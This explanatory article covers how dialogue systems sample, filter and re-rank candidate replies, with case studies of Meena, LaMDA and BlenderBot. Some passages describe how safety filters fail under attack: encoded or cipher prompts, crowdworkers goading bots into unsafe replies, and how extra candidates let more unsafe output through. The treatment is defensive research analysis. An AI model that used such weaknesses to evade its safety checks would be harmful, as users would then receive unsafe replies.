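# Filtering and re-ranking candidate replies in dialogue systems: how it works and what it does for safety and quality

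## How a dialogue system chooses among several candidate replies

A dialogue system is a computer program, such as a chatbot or AI assistant, that converses with people in ordinary language. Nearly all current ones run on a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the simplest design, single-pass generation, the model writes one reply and the user sees it. Some systems instead write several candidate replies, discard those that a classifier scores as unsafe, sometimes check claims against outside sources, and show the highest-scoring candidate. Google's LaMDA (2022) is the standard example. Writing sixteen candidates takes roughly sixteen times the computation of writing one, so the method is worth using only if the chosen reply is safer or better than the first would have been. It is often unclear from published results how much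 of an improvement comes from choosing among candidates and how much from a better model, because developers tend to change both at once.

### Sampling a reply

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end.

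Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. It tends to produce generic, repetitive text, and the same input always gives the same output, so running it sixteen times would produce sixteen copies of one candidate. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up in about 44% of runs and "the" in about a third. Each later step depends on the words already chosen, so two runs that differ at the first word can end as quite different replies. Sampling several times therefore gives the system a set of candidates.

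When a system samples from the full vocabulary, odd tokens come up often enough to spoil sentences. Each one is improbable, but there are tens of thousands of them. Course slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* give an exaggerated example: "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel." Two common settings reduce this problem.

The system divides every logit u by the temperature τ before the softmax, so the probability of token i becomes e^(u(i)/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens. In the four-word example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At τ = 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

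Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, a method that *Decoding Decoded* (2024) credits to Fan and colleagues (2018). With k = 2, the toy model could continue only with "all" or "the", at 57% and 43% after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. A similar method, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step.

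If the sampling temperature is too low, the candidates are too similar to choose between, and if it is too high, many of them are poor. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Lambert suggests a temperature of 0.7 to 1.0 when a reward model will choose among the candidates. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) drew 16 candidates for the basic version of the model, using top-k sampling with k = 40 and no temperature adjustment.

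Even with sensible settings, the candidates are more alike than one might expect. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared repeated replies from each of 23 models with human answers to the same prompts in 13 languages. On a similarity measure where 1 means the closest match in meaning, replies from the same model averaged 0.857 and human answers averaged 0.657. Sampling rules meant to increase variety help only a little. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 81% of same-model reply pairs still scored above 0.7 under one such rule. Both papers used open-ended prompts with many good answers, so the similarity isn't due to there being only one right answer. A set of sixteen candidates may therefore contain only three or four different ideas.

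### Filtering and ranking

Thoppilan and colleagues report that LaMDA generates candidate replies, filters them for safety, grounds them, and then re-ranks them. The safety filter removes any candidate whose safety score falls below a threshold. Grounding means looking up factual claims in outside sources and rewriting what the sources don't support. The ranker scores the remaining candidates, and the system shows the user the candidate with the highest score, or a fixed, harmless fallback reply if none remain. Many systems skip one of these stages or merge two of them.

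A filter and a ranker may both be neural networks that score replies, but the system uses their scores differently. A filter rejects any candidate with a failing safety score, however charming or useful it is. A ranker weighs several qualities together, so a candidate that is weak in one can still be chosen if it is strong enough in the others.

Suppose a user asks how to open a stuck jar, and the system writes four candidates. The replies and scores here are invented.

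| Candidate | Safety | Quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Run the lid under hot water for a minute, then twist it with a dry towel." | 0.97 | 0.66 | 1.63 |
| B. "Tap all round the rim with the back of a heavy knife. Works every time." | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 |
| C. "Jars can be like that." | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.19 |
| D. "Put on a rubber glove so your hand doesn't slip." | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.56 |

With a safety threshold of 0.80, the filter removes B. The ranker then compares A, C and D on quality alone and chooses A, which has the highest score at 0.66. A system with no filter that ranked replies by the sum of the two scores would have shown B, because its lead in quality is larger than its shortfall in safety.

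Setting the threshold means deciding how much usefulness to give up for safety. At 0.98, only C passes, which is safe but useless. At 0.995, no candidate passes and the user gets the fallback reply. Single-pass generation would have shown whichever candidate came first. If each of the four was equally likely to come first, the average quality would have been 0.60, and the user would have seen B a quarter of the time. In this example, filtering and ranking improve quality slightly and remove one doubtful reply.

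### Where the scores come from

The scores come from models trained on human judgements. People can label replies one at a time. For example, Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers mark whether each reply was sensible, specific, interesting and safe, then trained the model to predict those marks. Such a classifier outputs a probability, and training penalises it for assigning a low probability to the label people gave.

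In the other method, an annotator sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one, which is often easier than giving a mark out of ten. A reward model trained on such choices, also called a preference model, is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score, r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen reply is one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind. To reduce it, training raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's.

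The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every reply to a given message leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure. This doesn't affect a ranker, which only compares replies to the same message. But a filter with a fixed threshold needs a score that means the same thing from one message to the next, and comparisons within a message don't provide one. Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" on single replies are more natural training data for a filter.

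Both kinds of score reflect the habits of the people whose judgments they are based on. Annotators disagree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which is correct, but also longer and more cautious. A reward model cannot determine from that one choice whether the user preferred the answer for its correctness, length or caution. If longer or more cautious answers are also correct often enough in the data, the model will learn to give higher scores for length and caution.

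### What a filter's error rates imply

Filters pass some unsafe candidates and reject some safe ones, and how much these errors matter depends on the share of the generator's candidates that are unsafe. For example, if 200 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, a filter that misses 10% of unsafe candidates and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones will pass 20 unsafe candidates and 760 safe ones. About 2.6% of the 780 candidates that pass are then unsafe.

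The same filter might receive candidates from a generator that is unsafe 95% of the time, for example when a user has found a wording that reliably draws out bad replies. Of 1,000 candidates, 95 of the 950 unsafe ones pass, along with 47 or 48 of the 50 safe ones, so about 67% of the replies that pass are unsafe. The filter's error rates are unchanged. It still divides the odds of unsafe to safe by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%), which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 1 to 38, and odds of 19 to 1 into 2 to 1.

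*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a general formula for the share of good answers among those that pass an imperfect checker. If p is the share of good answers before checking, and good and bad answers pass at rates T and F, the share after checking is 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (F/T)). The formula does not include the number of candidates, so drawing more of them does not change that share. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same dependence on the generator for mathematical reasoning. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this limit in programming tasks, where weaker models could not match the best ones through repeated attempts because too much faulty code passed the tests.

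Writing more candidates does make it more likely that at least one passes the filter. When 95% of candidates are unsafe, the filter rejects any one candidate with probability 0.8575, and all 16 with probability 0.8575^16, or about 8.5%. A system that wrote and filtered one candidate would show an unsafe reply 9.5% of the time, a safe one just under 5% and the fallback 86%. With 16 candidates and a ranker that doesn't take safety into account, the figures are about 61% unsafe, 30.5% safe and 8.5% fallback. Against a hostile message, writing more candidates gives the filter more chances to pass an unsafe reply, which the user may then see instead of the fallback.

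The invented error rates are fairly close to measured ones. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, set each of eight classifiers to flag at most 5% of safe items. Theirs caught 93.2% of harmful responses, and the next best, Mistral's Shieldstral, caught 65.7%. They built the classifier to review logged conversations, but a similar score could equally well filter candidate replies. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 classifiers on a different, partly adversarial collection. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the most balanced on final responses, missed 10.60% of the unsafe ones and flagged 14.76% of the safe ones. The table applies the arithmetic above to these rates.

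| Filter | Unsafe among survivors, generator 20% unsafe | Unsafe among survivors, generator 95% unsafe | All 16 rejected, generator 95% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2.6% | 67% | 8.5% |
| Iris Content Guard (Ovalle and colleagues) | 1.8% | 58% | 15% |
| Shieldstral (Ovalle and colleagues) | 8.3% | 87% | 0.06% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B (Wu and colleagues) | 3.0% | 70% | 8.4% |

Changing the filter affects the unsafe share much less than moving from the 20% generator to the 95% generator. Even the best filter leaves a much larger unsafe share with the 95% generator than the weakest filter does with the 20% one. A low fallback rate doesn't mean that a filter is safe. Shieldstral at this setting almost never rejects all 16 candidates because it passes about a third of the unsafe ones.

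Error rates also depend on the threshold and the traffic. Ovalle and colleagues found that a general-purpose model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had the second-best overall accuracy on responses but caught only 48.3% of harmful ones at the 5% limit. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to set a threshold between them. On ordinary harmless text conversations, the filters in *PGuard* (2026) blocked between 2.3% and 2.8% of responses on average, about half the rate assumed in the example. The training labels also contain errors. The panel of language models that labelled much of Iris Content Guard's training data agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 83% of responses.

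This arithmetic assumes that the filter's errors on different candidates are independent, but candidates from one model are too similar for that. If all 16 candidates were identical, the filter would reject all of them 86% of the time instead of 8.5%. Real systems fall somewhere between these two rates.

Checking the same candidate repeatedly and taking a majority vote doesn't necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* constructs a case in which 60% of wrong answers pass the check on most attempts. Voting over many checks lowers the share of good answers, among those that pass, from 56% to 50%, because wrong answers that usually pass a single check almost always pass the vote.

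Hostile users can also undermine the generator and the filter at once. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's combined accuracy score (F1) on final responses was 86% overall, but 35% when the test prompts were written in a cipher or another encoding. An attack that makes most candidates unsafe may well also make the filter misjudge them.

### A fair test against single-pass generation

Because the generator influences the result so much, a comparison that changes both the generator and the selection method can't show the effect of selection alone. A fair test changes only how the system picks the reply and keeps the generator, its sampling settings, the prompts and the raters the same. In best-of-N, the system samples N candidates and shows the one a ranker scores highest. This method suits such a test because, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) notes, it doesn't change the generator's weights.

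*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested selection by a reward model on 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, one fixed model generated eight replies and the reward model chose one. The baseline was a random choice from the same eight. A random choice is equivalent to generating a single reply, so the difference between the two measures the effect of selection alone. The weakness is that two other reward models judged the results instead of people, and they may miss the same flaws as the reward model being tested.

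Published dialogue systems seldom keep re-ranking separate from training. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) mention in *LaMDA*, Google's announcement of the system, that the classifiers that choose among LaMDA's candidates also cleaned its generator's training data. Comparing the finished system with the untrained one therefore measures the combined effect of re-ranking and training on cleaned data. *The One-Word Census* (2026) warns that commercial providers don't reliably honour the sampling settings a tester requests, and that a single sample per prompt can mislead. A fair test should also count fallback replies, because a system could get a perfect safety score by giving one to every message.

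Researchers judge the replies in several ways. In human ratings, people score a reply or compare it with another without knowing which system wrote either, ideally with both systems answering the same prompts. In adversarial probing, testers try to draw out bad replies. This produces a much higher failure rate than ordinary use would, and is more informative about the 95% case than the 20% one. In tests on live users, the operator randomly assigns real conversations to different selection methods and records what people do, such as how long they keep talking, which measures engagement and only indirectly quality.

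## Meena: ranking sampled replies by likelihood

Google's chatbot Meena is one of the few dialogue systems whose developers tested the same generator with one candidate and with several. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) drew 20 candidates for each message and showed the one to which the generator gave the highest probability. They used no reward model, yet people rated the chosen replies clearly higher than single samples. This is a little surprising, because researchers had for years blamed dull chatbots on high-probability replies.

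### Bland replies and mutual information

Chatbots of the mid-2010s often answered "I don't know" to any question. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) attributed this partly to how common such phrases are. In their training set of film subtitles, 0.45% of all sentences contained "I don't know", so it is a fairly probable reply to almost anything. The probability of a real answer to "How old are you?" is split among all the possible ages. Their model's top reply to that question was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five".

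Their remedy was to score a reply by its mutual information with the message, which measures how much more probable the reply is after this message than it is in general. If S is the message and T the reply, the score is

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

The weight λ sets how heavily the score penalises generic replies. At λ = 0, the score is ordinary likelihood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "I don't know" has a probability of 2% after "How old are you?" and 1% in general, while "Twenty-five" has a probability of 0.4% after the question and 0.01% in general. At λ = 0, "I don't know" ranks first because it is five times as probable after the question. At λ = 1, "Twenty-five" ranks first because the question makes it 40 times as probable as usual, but makes "I don't know" only twice as probable.

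Bayes' rule gives a second version of the formula. It replaces log p(T) with log p(T|S) + log p(S) − log p(S|T). The term log p(S) is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves

(1 − λ) log p(T|S) + λ log p(S|T)

The new term, p(S|T), is the probability of the message given the reply. Someone who saw only the reply "Twenty-five" could make a decent guess at the question, but "I don't know" could follow almost any message.

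A system can calculate p(S|T) only once a reply is finished, so Li and colleagues generated a long list of candidates with the ordinary model and re-ranked it using a second model trained with messages and replies swapped. Five judges compared the results for each of 1,000 Twitter messages. They preferred the re-ranked replies to the ordinary ones by an average margin of 0.11, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.14. The gain is modest, and the judges were instructed to prefer specific replies, which the formula also favors.

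Re-ranking also requires at least one good candidate. In the subtitle experiments, four stock phrases made up 32% of the ordinary model's replies, and Li and colleagues found that re-ranking its candidates helped less than applying the penalty as the model chose each word.

Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used a version of this method shortly before Meena. It sampled 16 candidate replies and kept the one that made the user's message most probable. The chosen replies were more varied, and judges in some comparisons preferred them to replies written by people. The score worked poorly as a direct training target, because the generator soon learned to raise it by repeating the user's message, which makes that message very easy to guess.

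### Sample-and-rank

Meena is a network with 2.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It chooses replies by a method Adiwardana and colleagues call sample-and-rank. The system draws N candidates independently by random sampling, then keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability, so no second model is needed for ranking. In the main experiments, N was 20 and the temperature was 0.88, slightly below the neutral setting of 1.

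The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer replies tend to score lower. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a five-token reply would have a probability of about 3% and a ten-token reply about 0.1%. The Meena paper describes the chosen reply as the most probable candidate, but its printed examples are ordered by log-probability divided by the number of tokens, which removes most of the penalty for length.

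The usual alternative at the time was beam search, which looks for the most probable reply without sampling. It keeps a fixed number of partial replies, say ten. At each step it extends each of them with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results and keeps the best ten. Greedy decoding is the special case in which it keeps only one. Beam search isn't guaranteed to find the most probable reply, but it usually gets much closer than random sampling does.

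Adiwardana and colleagues ran both methods on the question "Why do you like the ocean?" and printed the ten highest-ranked replies from each. These are some of them, the first one shortened:

| Rank | Sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I love the beach. I like that it doesn't have anything in it..." | "Why don't you like the ocean?" |
| 3 | "The sea sounds cool and it's really satisfying to swim in." | "I don't like the ocean. I love it." |
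| 8 | "It's pretty and soothing." | "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean!" |

All ten beam search replies are variations on two sentences, and neither gives a reason for liking the ocean. The sampled replies include one about snorkelling, Hawaii and a marine biology course. Ranking the beam search replies makes very little difference because they are so similar.

Random sampling produces the less common words that make a reply specific, but it sometimes produces a word that makes no sense. One very improbable token lowers the score of the whole reply, so ranking by probability tends to remove these replies. The method depends on a good generator, because if the model gives sensible but unusual words too little probability, sampling rarely produces them and ranking discards the replies that contain them.

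### How crowdworkers scored the replies

To measure quality, Adiwardana and colleagues introduced the sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA. A crowdworker first judges whether a reply makes sense in its context. Replies that are confusing, illogical, out of place or factually wrong fail, and are also counted as not specific. If the reply passes, the crowdworker judges whether it is specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible response to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks, whereas a reply that mentions Roger Federer would count as specific. SSA is the average of the percentages of sensible and specific replies.

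The second question, whether a reply is specific, is meant to stop a bot from scoring well by being vague. The researchers built a program, GenericBot, that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers labelled 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT. They labelled none of GenericBot's replies specific, against 39% for DialoGPT, which gives SSA scores of 35% for GenericBot and 51% for DialoGPT.

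In a static test, each system replied to the same 1,477 short conversations of one to three turns, and five crowdworkers labelled each reply. In an interactive test, people chatted freely with each system for at least 14 turns. Human replies scored 82% in the static test and 86% in the interactive test. In the interactive test, people made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time.

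Individual labels are noisy. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the crowdworkers' agreement was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Average scores are steadier, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across seven repeats of the static test on one model. SSA doesn't measure empathy or humour, among other qualities. Nobody outside Google could repeat the tests exactly because, as Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Google released neither the model nor the wording of the questions. They add that the people in the published conversations were employees who knew which bot they were talking to, and that some opened with "Hi Meena!"

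### One, 20 and 400 candidates

Adiwardana and colleagues ran the static test with N set to 1 (single-pass generation), 20 and 400. Going from 1 to 20 raised SSA by about 10 points, several times the variation between repeats. The generator was the same throughout, so the improvement came from selection.

This makes it possible to estimate how much of Meena's lead over DialoGPT came from ranking. In the static test, the basic version of Meena with 20 candidates scored 72% and DialoGPT scored 51%. DialoGPT ran without re-ranking because Microsoft hadn't released the second model that its method needs. Without the 10 points from ranking, Meena would have scored about 62%, so ranking accounted for roughly half of its 21-point lead. The rest came from a larger model, different training data and other differences. The estimate is rough because DialoGPT might also have gained from ranking.

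Increasing the number of candidates (N) from 20 to 400 barely improved specificity and reduced sensibleness. Similar declines appeared in later best-of-N experiments with other rankers.

The likelihood score is probably the cause. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 machine-written passages ranging from very improbable to very probable. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap. Very improbable passages were mostly nonsense, while very probable ones tended to repeat themselves or copy the prompt. Fewer than 0.5% of random samples were probable enough to be past the point where ratings began to fall.

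Such samples are rare, but a ranker that selects the most probable candidate will pick one whenever it appears. If their share is 0.5%, the chance that at least one of N samples lies beyond the turning point is 1 − 0.995^N, which is 0.5% for one sample, 9.5% for 20 and 87% for 400. These percentages don't apply directly to Meena, because the passages were 30-token continuations of web text by a different model, GPT-2. But they show how a ranker can improve replies with 20 candidates and worsen them with 400.

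The most probable text isn't typical text, as a weighted coin illustrates. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. But nearly every real sequence has around 60 heads, because there are so many more sequences of that kind. Ordinary conversation likewise contains some less expected words, so a reply that always uses the most expected word doesn't read like one a person would write.

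Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, put this in terms of information, the negative logarithm of a text's probability. They propose that good text carries about as much information as natural text does on average, and that quality falls when it carries much more or much less. Quality ratings from several tasks fit this idea, though the researchers call their evidence preliminary. If they are right, a likelihood ranker should favor replies with a middle likelihood instead of the highest.

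The 10-point gain may not carry over to other systems either. Roller and colleagues tested sample-and-rank with 20 candidates on Facebook's BlenderBot. They had the bot talk to itself and asked judges which version they would rather have a long conversation with. Judges preferred sample-and-rank to a tuned beam search by 52% to 48%, while top-k sampling without ranking tied with the same beam search. These results suggest little benefit from ranking, but each comparison had only about 140 judgements, so a preference of less than about 58% to 42% could easily have been chance. The judges were also choosing the more engaging speaker, whereas ranking by probability mostly removes replies that don't make sense.

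The same experiments suggest that beam search's replies were dull partly because they were short. When Roller and colleagues set a minimum length of 20 tokens, judges preferred the resulting replies to those from ordinary beam search by 83% to 17%.

### From 72% to 79%

The full version of Meena scored 79% in free conversation, 7 points more than the basic version. Both versions used 20 candidates, so this difference is separate from the gain from raising N from 1 to 20.

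Adiwardana and colleagues gained the first 2 points by replacing sampling from the whole vocabulary at temperature 0.88 with top-k sampling at k = 40 and temperature 1. SSA rose from 72% to 74% in both tests. The ranker stayed the same, so the improvement came from better candidates, although it is small enough that chance could account for some of it.

The other 5 points came mainly from a filter against repetition. About a third of the basic version's conversations contained repetition towards the end. In one example, a user asked whether Meena was lying and got the reply "I'd love to go to Japan too." The next three messages got almost the same answer. The filter is a rule that removes any candidate sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. SSA in free conversation rose from 74% to 79%, compared with 86% for people.

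The rule works like the filters described earlier, but it removes repetitive candidates instead of unsafe ones. With 20 candidates, the system can usually drop a repetitive reply and still have others to show. Ranking by likelihood probably makes such a rule more necessary, because copying earlier text raises a reply's likelihood. Some of the 5-point gain may therefore come from removing repetition that the ranker itself caused.

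The full version also had a safety classifier that removed potentially sensitive or toxic candidates. Adiwardana and colleagues mention it only briefly and don't report results without it, how often it rejected candidates, or how many unsafe replies it missed. It was running while they collected the full version's conversations, so the 5-point gain may not come entirely from the repetition rule. SSA doesn't measure harm, and a rude or dangerous reply can be both sensible and specific, so Meena is evidence only about quality.

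### What replaced likelihood

Adiwardana and colleagues suggested trying other ranking scores, and within months other groups had trained models to rank replies. For Baidu's *PLATO-2*, Bao, He and colleagues (2020) trained a model to tell the real reply to a message from one taken at random from elsewhere in the data, and used its output as a coherence score. They argue that likelihood favours safe, generic replies, while p(S|T) favours replies that repeat the user's words. In a test on retrieved candidates, the top choice was right 75% of the time with the coherence score, 70% with likelihood and 61% with p(S|T). The lead over likelihood is small, and the result might differ for sampled candidates.

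Microsoft researchers used people's reactions instead. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes DialogRPT, a set of rankers trained on 133 million pairs of replies, mostly from Reddit. Given two comments on the same post, written within an hour of each other, the models learned to give the higher score to the one with more upvotes or more replies. The training penalty is the same as for the preference models described earlier. Likelihood predicted these reactions poorly, and did worse than a crude baseline based only on which words tend to attract feedback.

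Upvotes and reply counts measure popularity, not quality, and questions do well partly because they invite an answer. Thoppilan and colleagues at Google kept Meena's sample-and-rank method for LaMDA's untuned baseline, but ranked the finished system's candidate replies with scores learned from crowdworkers' labels.

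## BlenderBot: a safety classifier with a fallback reply

Meena had a safety classifier, but its developers published no results for it. Later in 2020, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook tested one on their own chatbot, BlenderBot, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. When the classifier flagged a reply as unsafe, the system sent a stock reply instead. In conversations where people were trying to provoke the bot, the share of safe replies rose from 55% to 94%. The generator was the same in both versions, so the gain came from the classifier and the stock reply. BlenderBot wrote one reply and the user saw either that or the fallback, so the system didn't compare finished candidates.

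### Two checks on every turn

The classifier labels a message safe or unsafe, and its best version also reads the preceding conversation. The system runs it first on the user's message and then on the bot's draft reply. If it labels either one unsafe, the user gets a fallback reply.

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of fallback. One was a bland apology that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." The other changed the subject by asking "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and then proposing a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 that people had judged safe. The fallback becomes part of the conversation history, so the bot can carry on if the user takes up the new topic.

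Checking the user's message helps because a reply that is harmless by itself can still be a terrible answer to that message. One tester told the bot about going to the park to take people's things while they weren't looking. The unmodified BlenderBot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun," while the version with the safety layer suggested talking about Cheetos.

BlenderBot goes straight to its fallback reply, whereas a system with many candidates, such as LaMDA, can try another when one fails. BlenderBot's approach is safer against a hostile message, but users get the stock reply even when a second attempt would have been fine.

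### Training the classifier on attacks

The first version of the classifier was trained on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and 24,000 examples from crowdworkers, who wrote 16,000 of them to fool an earlier classifier. All the training examples were single messages written by people, but the classifier was meant to check a bot's messages in conversation.

Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to talk to various bots for 14 turns and goad them into unsafe replies. After each reply, the worker marked it safe or unsafe and guessed what share of the population would find it offensive. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting dataset has 5,784 dialogues containing 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those.

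At first, workers usually swore at the bot, which existing classifiers detected easily. New instructions suggested open questions on sensitive subjects instead. Workers then wrote fewer offensive messages but drew more unsafe replies from the bots. They also got better at this with practice, both across conversations and within each one, as they found that bot's weaknesses.

On held-out dialogues of this kind, training on the new data raised the classifier's F1 score for unsafe messages from 61 to 81. A version that saw only the latest message scored 78. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to recognize attacks, though it helped that the training and test dialogues came from the same collection.

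### Comparison with other methods

For the main safety test, Xu and colleagues took 180 of these adversarial dialogues, had each system write the next reply, and asked three people to judge every reply. A separate test measured how engaging the bots were in ordinary chat. Judges saw two conversations, one with a modified bot and one with the original, and chose the bot they would rather have a long conversation with.

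| System | Safe replies under attack | Judges preferring it to the original | Changes of subject in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 55.0% | – | – |
| Safety trained into the generator | 75.6% | 46% | 0.0% |
| First safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Classifier trained on attacks, plus topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

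The original bot gave 81 unsafe replies out of 180, and the classifier trained on attacks reduced that to 10. Adding the topic classifier removed another four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the engagingness results in the table, only the 37% differs significantly from an even split.

The 94.4% is probably somewhat too high. The test dialogues came from attacks on six other bots, and workers learned to exploit the particular bot they were talking to, so people attacking the winning system directly would probably have broken it more often. Its known failures contain no offensive words. For example, when asked whether it had a least favourite country, the bot said it lived in the US and hated it there, and neither check caught the reply.

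To train safety into the generator, Xu and colleagues ran the classifier over the training conversations. Wherever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. The generator learned to change the subject itself, so it needed no classifier in use. This helps when a model is released publicly, because anyone who downloads it can leave out a separate classifier. But the generator trained this way gave safe replies 75.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a separate layer.

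The evidence on data cleaning is thinner because Xu and colleagues tested it only on smaller models and used a classifier instead of people to judge the results. Removing every flagged example from the pre-training data cut the share of flagged replies to Reddit prompts from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing every author with more than 12% flagged posts cut it only to 11.1%, because many generally polite people are occasionally offensive. After further training on cleaner conversations, both models had between 6% and 7% of their replies flagged, compared with 0.2% for a small model with safety trained in.

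Microsoft had removed offensive forums from DialoGPT's training data, yet people in the human test judged only 52.8% of its replies safe. This is weak evidence against data cleaning, because DialoGPT differs from BlenderBot in other ways. Cleaning could plausibly fail under attack because these models tend to agree with the user or copy the user's words, and a model trained without insults has had no chance to learn a better way to answer them.

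### False alarms and stock replies

In ordinary chat, most changes of subject are presumably false alarms, and they accumulate over a conversation. If they occur independently, a rate of 0.3% per reply means that about 3% of conversations with ten bot replies contain at least one. At 8%, the rate for the topic classifier, 57% do. This classifier flagged politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex or dating, all of which people discuss innocently. A user who wants to stay on such a subject may also trigger the classifier again with the next message.

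Judges may have disliked the bot with the topic classifier because it changed the subject so often. But when Xu and colleagues added the first safety classifier to that bot, it still changed the subject 8% of the time, and judges split 50–50 between it and the original. The researchers couldn't explain this result.

The engagingness test provides little evidence about how people feel when they get a fallback reply. The best classifier triggered a fallback about once in 330 replies, so most judges of that system probably never saw one. The system's 47% result mainly shows that false alarms were rare.

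The wording of the fallback seems to matter too. A bot trained to give the bland apology lost to the original 40% to 60%, a significant difference, while the equivalent bot that changed the subject lost only 46% to 54%. The apology also came up on 1.2% of ordinary prompts, compared with 0.2% for the change of subject, so its frequency may explain some of the difference.

### BlenderBot 3 in public

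BlenderBot 2 had safety trained into its generator. For its successor, Meta (formerly Facebook) returned to a separate classifier. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that their evaluations had found this approach safer without making the bot less engaging. The new bot had 175 billion parameters and could search the internet. Its safety layer checked both sides of the conversation, as before. Meta also added a list of forbidden words, along with stock replies about self-harm and medical questions.

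Meta opened the bot to adults in the United States in August 2022 and let them flag bad replies. Within days, Fortune (2022) reported that the bot had shown signs of antisemitic sentiment. The published rates of flagged replies were low:

- In an early trial with users recruited through advertising, people flagged 0.16% of 9,197 messages as rude or inappropriate, or about 15 messages.
- Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the company's announcement, gives a rate of 0.11% for 260,000 messages from the first days after launch.
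- Between August and November, users flagged 0.10% of 2.76 million messages, according to Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*.

These rates greatly understate the problem, because users reacted, positively or negatively, to only about 4.5% of the bot's messages. In the 2023 study, Xu and colleagues also took samples of the messages and had three crowdworkers judge each one. By majority vote, 1.1% were inappropriate, about ten times the rate at which users flagged them. If the samples are representative, roughly 30,000 inappropriate messages passed the safety layer in three and a half months. Users' flags were also unreliable, since crowdworkers judged nearly half of the messages that users flagged as inappropriate to be good.

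The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter of conversations met this threshold. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in these conversations and 0.6% in the rest. How hostile users are depends partly on publicity. People who came through advertising before the launch were much less adversarial than those who arrived after the press coverage.

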